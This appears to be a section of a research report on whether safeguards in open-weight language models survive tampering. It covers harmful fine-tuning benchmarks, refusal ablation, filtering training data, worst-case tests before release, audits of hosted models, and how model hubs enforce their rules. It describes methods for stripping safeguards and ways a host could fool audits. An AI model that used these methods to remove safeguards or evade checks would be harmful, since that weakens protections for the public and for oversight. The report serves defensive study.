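Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning and that the model kept its harmless abilities. Other researchers have had trouble confirming the part about abilities. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 models on harmful material for 500 steps and tested them every 100. They took safety *S* to be the share of questions about hazardous biology that a model got wrong, and capability *C* to be its average score on three general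 tests. Their measure of tamper resistance adds up the product over the whole attack:

∫ *S*(*t*) *C*(*t*) d*t*

A model whose safeguards last 400 steps therefore scores better than one whose safeguards fail after 50, even if both models end up in the same state.

The TAR version of Llama 3 8B came last. Its safety averaged 0.917 during the attack, and its capability averaged 0.144. It did worse than random guessing on both hazardous and ordinary questions, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. In that case, its high safety score mostly reflects damage to the model. Another defense, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity during training. A version with this defense scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316 for an undefended model of the same size.

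### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran a much broader test with their suite, TamperBench. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses. Two used harmless fine-tuning to imitate accidents, six trained the model on harmful material, and one disturbed its internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and method, they tried dozens of variations and kept the most damaging.

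The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A variation counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, so a model that began at 50% had to stay at or above 45%. Without this limit, the search would have favored badly damaged models that comply with everything but have little knowledge left. In one case, the variation with the highest harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%.

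All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Their average score over all the malicious methods was almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not have needed to find the best method.

The added defenses helped little. TAR lowered Llama's worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the exam before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. A defense called CRL, which disrupts the model's internal handling of harmful requests, preserved the exam score but left the worst-case score at 0.87. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. CRL might slightly protect the accounting firm from weakening the safeguards by accident,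 but it would hardly slow down someone trying to remove them.

Most of the models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also tried one or two of the methods on two larger ones. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model. But the largest open-weight models are many times bigger, and nobody has run the full suite on them. Every defense failed in the test, and Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defenses "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model will stay safe.

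### Why defenses look stronger in their inventors' tests

Papers that introduce a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, according to Casper and colleagues. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best last only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens.

Part of this gap may come from counting examples instead of steps, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. But Hossain and colleagues describe the inventors' claims as thousands or tens of thousands of steps, which would be far too high.

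How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on the strength of the test attack. Hossain and colleagues retrained two of the defenses, TAR and Booster, and tuned them against a deliberately weak attack, because the inventors had designed them with weaker attackers in mind. Tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which on its own would look like an almost complete success. Against a full-strength attack, however, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82.

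Developers of defenses also tend to test against the kind of attack they trained against. A method like TAR prepares a model for the attacks it simulates, but a real attacker can use others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simpler changes to a model succeeded 16% to 96% of the time against defenses built to resist fine-tuning.

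Inventors also test their defenses in different ways, which makes it hard to notice when a defense that makes a model safer also makes it less capable. And a team that has worked on a defense for a year has less reason than a rival to look for an attack that breaks it.

Outside testers can make the opposite mistake and set up a defense badly. For most of the retrained defenses, Hossain and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit other models. This could explain some of the failures, but probably not many, because the five defended versions of Llama came from the defenses' inventors, and Booster and TAR still failed after tuning.

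The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of what it costs to remove, even when the number is accurate. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the computer, software and skill to run several thousand. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's safeguards only exposes what the model has already learned. If its training data included nothing about how locks work, the modified model would no longer refuse to help a burglar, but it would have no information about locks to give. An attacker would have to train it on the subject, which takes far more data than changing how it responds to requests.

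In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first searched the training text for a list of technical terms. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In the milder one, a small classifier read some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

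The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on related but harmless biology. When the models had to judge possible answers without seeing them listed as options, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defenses added after training could withstand.

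Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid another defense called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtering is therefore the better protection against accidents, since a firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on tax questions will not teach it virology in the process.

Judging by later estimates, Stephen Casper seems to have overstated the filter's durability when the study came out. A University of Oxford (2025) announcement quoted him as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing.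 Some of them work at AISI, as Casper does.

Their own experiments used models that read protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on everything else. Both the effect and the cost of undoing it grew with model size. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80.

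Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect data to be harder to get. The dataset and exams they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and they guess that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If they are right, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. This is a real obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a government, and as with refusal ablation, only one person has to overcome it.

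In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. While training on the filtered text, they regularly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the documents they had removed. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

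| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger, but the absolute numbers are less encouraging. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model. They are also far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends on the papers' style as well as their facts, and a model can presumably pick up a style quickly. The suppression also somewhat worsened performance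 on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

Filtering out only part of the text on a subject may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several sources of biological text by about half when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. Evidently gpt-oss could learn enough from the text that remained.

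A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract got past every combination of defenses. This is a serious gap because many current models can search the web. Its severity depends on whether a model ignorant of a subject can find and recognize the right document, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of that in large models.

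### Why filtering cannot protect honesty

Deleting documents from the training data can make it hard for a model to produce a specific recipe, because the recipe appears in relatively few documents and a model trained on none of them can't easily reconstruct it. Deletion can't prevent lying in the same way. A model that can answer a tax question correctly already has nearly everything it needs to give a wrong answer on purpose, and the same is true of flattering a user or favoring one company's products. Even deleting every account of fraud and deceit would not make these behaviors impossible, and it would remove much of what the model needs to recognize fraud and deceit.

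Earlier experiments fit this reasoning. Two teams removed toxic and other harmful text from their models' training data, and after safety training these models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from one of these projects and found that the filtered versions did not consistently withstand this better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests or loyalty to a set of principles. They call this speculation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on honesty, though it would be surprising if honesty were an exception.

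Filtering therefore protects the public from some criminal uses of a stripped model, but not the accounting firm from a stranger who slants the model's advice, because that advice draws only on ordinary knowledge of tax and business.

It is also poorly suited to hacking, the ability that caused so much concern about GLM-5.3, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an open problem. Z.ai would also have had to give up an ability that was a selling point.

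### Training safety in from the start

A developer can rewrite harmful text in the training data instead of deleting it. In safety pretraining, the model learns during the first stage of training from harmful passages recast as warnings or lessons, tags that mark text as harmful, and examples of refusals. Developers hope this will spread safety throughout the model instead of concentrating it in one mechanism that a small edit can remove.

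In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety pretraining survives refusal ablation. They took six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each trained with a different combination of safety methods, and gave each version 50 harmful requests before and after ablation. The version trained on rewritten text, without tags or refusals, declined the most requests before ablation but many fewer afterward. The version that combined all the methods still declined most requests after ablation, and its behavior changed least.

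This is the most hopeful result for refusals so far, but it is a small one. The same ablation procedure had no effect on an ordinary Qwen3 model, which suggests that the attack was fairly weak, and the researchers did not adapt it to each model as a determined attacker would. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, although none of their six versions isolated the effect of refusal training. Resistance to ablation also may not carry over to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same safety pretraining project, with disappointing results.

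### Testing the stripped model before release

If a developer can't keep the safeguards in place, it can at least test what the model would do without them, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

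The biology tests measured whether the model could plan an attack, find mistakes in laboratory procedures and answer questions that depend on practical experience. The altered model beat human experts on written questions about biological threats but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, by one point on one test and scored below it on OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organization, the altered model matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

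The extra training made no clear difference to the model's hacking ability. The model trailed o3 on security competitions, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had assumed that people would remove the model's refusals, and hundreds of versions with ablated refusals have since appeared, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*.

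OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison with other open-weight models put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers did not give the other models the same malicious training, so those models could probably be made more dangerous than the results showed. The test may also have understated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because the training data was limited and the tools were simple.

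Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model with existing ones can also miss gains that add up over many releases. If ten successive releases each scored three points above the best open-weight model before them, each could pass as a small addition, but together they would raise the best score by 30 points. The test also measured only what an altered gpt-oss could do, not whether it would be honest with an unsuspecting user.

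Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, and only gpt-oss came with a report of tests under tampering. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance in any of the ten, though some developers may have done such work without publishing it. AISI recommends worst-case tests that include malicious fine-tuning, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for tests of resistance to refusal ablation before any open release.

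There appears to be no similar survey of the models released in 2026, but at least one newer developer has reported a worst-case test. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study of the company's Inkling models, along with tests by four independent organizations. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, which comparing top scores can miss. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

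## How is modification controlled when the model runs on someone else's servers?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers decides who can change them and can see how people use the model. Its customers see only the model's answers. They have no files to hash or signature to check, so they depend on the company's controls and on what they can infer from those answers.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

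Suppose the accounting firm wants a closed model to write like its tax advisers. It uploads examples, the developer trains a copy on its own computers, and the firm sends questions to that copy without receiving the weights. The developer can screen the examples before training, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, filter requests and answers afterward, and close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. The developer can't enforce any of these controls on someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

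Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two of these controls for customers who tune GPT-4o and related models. Software scans the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, the software simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if its answers are harmful too often. Customers can't change the thresholds.

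Testing the tuned model helps catch accidental damage, because harmless training examples can pass any scan and still weaken a model's refusals. But the scan and the test both cover only four kinds of content. These do not include insecure code, even though training on it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The simulated conversations used in the test would also probably not include a backdoor's trigger. *Jailbreak-Tuning* showed in 2025 that customers could still use the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to remove safeguards.

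OpenAI is winding down its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also blocked new training jobs from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Qi and colleagues altered with ten examples, are scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice.

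Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In February, the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) said that current customers could keep training those two models. Google Cloud offers an optional automatic evaluation after training (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*), though Google may run other checks. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (StreamingMeme, 2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that customers could tune in June. The software company Tessl reports that customers can tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

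OpenAI's withdrawal removes one way of altering its models. Some of its former customers will probably fine-tune open-weight models instead.

### Is the host serving the model it names?

Many customers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company because the largest ones need expensive hardware. The host could remove the model's refusals, quantize it, or answer with a cheaper model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define an honest service as one that satisfies, for every request *x*,

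*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *M*\*(*x*) is the range of answers the promised model would give, with their probabilities. *S*(*x*) is the same for the service, *D* is the distance between the two, and ε allows for harmless differences between computers. The full definition also requires honest billing. A customer can't detect a violation from one answer, because the same model often answers the same question differently. The customer has to collect many answers and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the promised model.

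Gao and colleagues built a test of this kind, called Model Equality Testing. It uses a measure of similarity between two answers, *k*(*a*, *b*), and computes

MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

where E means the average, *a* and *a*′ are answers from the host, and *b* and *b*′ are answers from the trusted copy. If the host runs the same model in the same way, answers are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues report that in mid-2024, 11 of 31 Llama services from nine companies failed this test. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical distortion 77.4% of the time.

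Such tests can fail to detect slight compression. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods on quantized copies of small models, and none reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

A failed test also doesn't prove that the host changed the weights. Some hosts add hidden instructions to every request, which changes the answers. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for such instructions by comparing the number of input tokens each host reported with the number the researchers sent. Five of nine services reported extra tokens, and Model Equality Testing rejected all five, although they may have been running the right model. A customer might still want to know about hidden instructions, but the remedy is different from the one for changed weights.

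*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. The tester runs the claimed model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the host:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. *s* is a token's surprisal (its negative log probability under the model), *H* is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from the model at that position, and σ² is the variance of that surprisal. Legitimate settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts produced under legitimate settings.

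On 26 apparently honest services, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers also simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected an older release of the same Qwen model. A copy stripped of its trained-in values might be even harder to detect, because it is usually closer to the original than an older release is.

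### What audits of hosts have found

In October 2026, Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used a much simpler method to check hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many of them. Parikh asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer. The score for a candidate model *m* is

Σ log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

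where *n* is how often *m* gave the same answer before, *N* is how many answers it gave to that question, and *V* is roughly the number of different answers from all the models. The small constant keeps one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The candidate with the highest score wins. In trials, 40 answers picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

In a $7.20 audit of 96 hosted services, 92 matched the model they advertised. The clearest mismatch was a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma in two of three replies, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma's tokenizer. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the billing evidence. By October 20 the service was no longer listed.

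This case involved real customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh let OpenRouter route ten requests for Maverick, and four were billed at Gemma's token counts. The evidence strongly suggests that people who asked for one model received another, but it doesn't show whether the host did this on purpose. A second mismatch, in a Kimi K2.5 service, probably occurred because the right model was running with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two mismatches.

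Moonshot AI tests hosts of its Kimi models because customers complained about uneven quality. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those from its own service. One measure is how often the host's model calls an outside tool, such as a search program, in the same cases as the official one:

*F*₁ = 2 × matching calls / (host's calls + official calls)

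The other measure is the share of tool calls that are correctly formatted. The table gives some November 2025 results for one version of Kimi K2. vLLM is free software for running models, not a host.

| Service | Agreement on when to call a tool | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, repeated runs | 84% on average | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
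| vLLM | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot AI's own service matched each other only about 84% of the time, so the company accepts any score above 80%. Nebius scored well below that, partly because its model called tools only 644 times, compared with 1,274 for the official service. Even if all 644 calls had matched the official service's, Nebius would have scored 67%.

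The low formatting score for vLLM suggests that many of the faults came from software rather than altered weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a user ran the published Kimi K2 weights, compared the results with the official service's, and described the first attempt as "broken". Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the early complaints to wrong settings, but also reports that less obvious differences between hosts were widespread. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable, but it has published the tests so that others can repeat them. A full run of the newer version of the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

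None of these audits was designed to find missing refusals. Moonshot AI measures ability, which refusal ablation barely affects. Parikh's method assigns an unfamiliar model to its nearest known relative, so a Llama model without its refusals would probably still be identified as Llama. To detect removed refusals, the accounting firm would have to add harmful requests to the test and compare how often the host's model and the trusted copy refuse.

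Comparing answers also depends on the host treating the tester like any other customer. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes hosts that always deviate from those that deviate only sometimes or choose a model based on the request. Parikh points out that a host could recognize the published questions and send only those to the genuine model. Secret questions that change regularly would make this harder. Zhou and colleagues add that outsiders have no reference weights for closed models, so they can check only whether a service has changed since they last sampled it.

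### Hardware attestation

The other remedy is to have the host's hardware report what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Intel and NVIDIA processors. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the host's operating system can't read or alter it. At startup, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor also supplies a signed report. The accounting firm's software can check both reports against the expected values before sending anything confidential.

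A measurement of the software covers the weights only if that software compares their hash with the developer's published hash and refuses to load weights that don't match. A host that swapped in a stripped copy would then fail the check, however similar its answers were to the original model's. Like a valid signature, a successful check would not rule out a backdoor in the original files.

Confidential computing slows the hardware only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processors handled 4% to 8% less work with it turned on, with a smaller loss for larger workloads. The need for the host's agreement is a larger obstacle. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defenses for hosted models and found that customers could not adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic ones on their own. A dishonest host can decline, although customers could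 refuse to buy from hosts that do.

Attestation also depends on nobody having tampered with the machine itself. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Bruce Schneier describes an inexpensive attack that defeated the protections of all three major chipmakers. It requires physical access to the server, which the hosting company has. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have favored speed over resistance to physical attacks. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless host or a remote intruder, but less well against a host willing to open its own machines.

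Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are slow. Zhou and colleagues cite a method that takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model of up to 13 billion weights ran correctly. A faster method has the host commit to a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which a verifier can check later. Both methods need the host's cooperation.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that a host sign a record linking its signing key to the hash of the deployed weights and a hardware report. Each answer would then carry a signature covering the request, the answer, the time and that hash. A firm that received bad tax advice could use the signature to show which model the host had claimed to be running. Without the hardware report, a dishonest host could sign the hash of one model and run another.

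On March 31, 2026, Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal with no official standing, and its expiry date was October 2. The proposed records also have no field for the operator's hidden instructions, so changing them would not invalidate any signatures.

### Changes from inside the company

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies and values.

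The case is borderline for this report because the change was to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, rather than to its weights. Like a change to the weights, it affected users who didn't know about it, but it was much easier to undo because xAI only had to restore the old text.

xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had circumvented the review, and promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without one. It was not the first such incident. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an episode in February.

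A review works only if the system enforces it. If the servers accept a new prompt or checkpoint only after two people approve it, a single employee can't make the change, and neither can a thief with one employee's login. A log of who changed what, and when, lets staff trace and reverse changes. Separate software can catch changes that bypass the review by regularly hashing the running weights and instructions and comparing the hashes with those of the approved versions. None of this would stop a thief who had enough logins to approve a change, and an administrator who can edit the log could hide a change.

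After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. This lets outsiders follow the changes, but they have to trust that the published text is the text in use. When Parikh sent a one-line question to a later model, Grok 4.7, through OpenRouter, the bill was for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Most of the difference was evidently a fixed block of added text. Parikh couldn't read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

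Two months after the May incident, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that users objected to the political slant of the answers that followed. Access controls would not have prevented this, because the company was entitled to make the change. Users could learn of the change only if xAI disclosed the new instructions or they noticed a difference in Grok's answers.

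## What rules apply to modified models, and are they enforced?

Once a model's weights are public, the limits on changing them come from the policies of model hubs, the developers' licenses and the law.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to transmit or generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to produce child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas adds that the company reserves the right to act on other kinds of content as new risks appear.

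None of these clauses mentions removing a model's refusals, so whether the policy covers a model modified this way depends largely on how Hugging Face interprets "designed".

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

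The ransomware model seems to break the policy by its maker's own account, so Hugging Face left it up either by mistake or because it read the rules very narrowly. The model behind the access conditions is a harder case because its name doesn't indicate a purpose, though it can presumably do much the same things as the one Hugging Face removed. If Hugging Face judges models by how their makers advertise them, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander name.

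Enforcement has been uneven in other areas too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models made to produce sexual images of real celebrities, which violates the same policy. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, repeats the company's statement that it removes such models but also notes reports of users uploading them.

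GitHub has a clearer rule for attack code, which is a comparable case. It allows dual-use material (useful for both attack and defense) and supports publishing exploits for research, but it may restrict access in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Under a similar rule for stripped models, security testers would know what is allowed, but most of the models would remain available.

NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face has had no visible effect on the policy. The version dated April 10, 2025 was still in place when ConductAtlas last captured it on October 21, 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. Huang promised that the hub would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder" and wrote that NVIDIA could help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation, but he did not mention stripped models. The October removal came after the announcement, but Hugging Face gave no reason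 for it, so there is no basis for crediting NVIDIA.

### Removal, access gates and warning labels

Hugging Face has several options short of deleting a model. ConductAtlas lists asking the uploader for changes, lowering the model's ranking, adding a warning tag and suspending the account. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds that the company may ask an uploader to put a model behind an access gate or make it private.

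Removing a popular stripped model stops new downloads from that page but leaves the copies that others have made. Something similar happened when Civitai, a site for image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced re-uploaded copies to Hugging Face. This is mixed evidence on whether removal works, because thousands of models came back on a better-known site, but they were at most about a tenth of those deleted. The rest may be on other sites or on people's own computers, where they are at least harder for a newcomer to find.

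An access gate makes users log in and accept conditions before they can download the files. It discourages casual users and leaves a record of which accounts asked for access. But the uploader runs the gate, and someone who removes a model's trained-in values for public release has little reason to turn people away. A gate would work better if a university or a security organization ran it and checked who was asking. Even then, anyone admitted could publish the files elsewhere.

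Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag adds a pop-up notice to a model's page, which visitors can dismiss by clicking "View Content". The notice can't stop the novelist, who came for a stripped model. It could in principle help the accounting firm, but it is a general content warning and doesn't mention altered weights. Software that fetches a model by name presumably never displays it. Lowering a model's ranking would do more to help people who don't know what they are getting, since many visitors found the fake Privacy Filter at the top of the trending list.

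### Has anyone enforced a license?

Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids deliberately removing the model's safeguards. There appears to be no public case of Meta or any other developer enforcing such a term against someone who removed a model's safeguards.

Enforcement is probably rare because it is difficult and would achieve little. Suppose a hobbyist removes Llama 4's trained-in values and publishes the result on Hugging Face. Meta could send Hugging Face a copyright takedown notice. If the hobbyist files a valid objection, Hugging Face informs Meta, which then has 14 business days to take legal action. To remove that one copy, Meta would have to sue someone who gave the file away for free and who may live abroad and use a false name. It might also have to persuade a court that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

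Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 has a more enforceable kind of condition. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the plain MIT license, but the full model has its own license. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as close to MIT, with permission to modify, fine-tune and sell the model. The one clause that differs requires a company whose group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months to pass a security review that Z.ai designs before it offers the model to others as a service.

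That clause reaches the largest cloud companies, which are easy to identify and locate, have lawyers, and would rather pass a review than fight over one model. It doesn't reach hobbyists or small hosts in countries with lax laws, and Cornelißen's account gives no indication that the license forbids removing refusals.

### Staged release

A developer can also delay releasing the weights and let a few trusted people use the model first. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held the weights back because, according to its model card, the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". For two weeks, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards. It published the weights on August 28, according to Cornelißen and IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), so noze's date of August 25 is probably wrong.

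The delay could have helped in two ways, first by allowing better safeguards. Cornelißen writes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved, but Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards easily a month afterward. People could have removed even excellent refusals, because nobody has yet built refusals that withstand modification. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were released.

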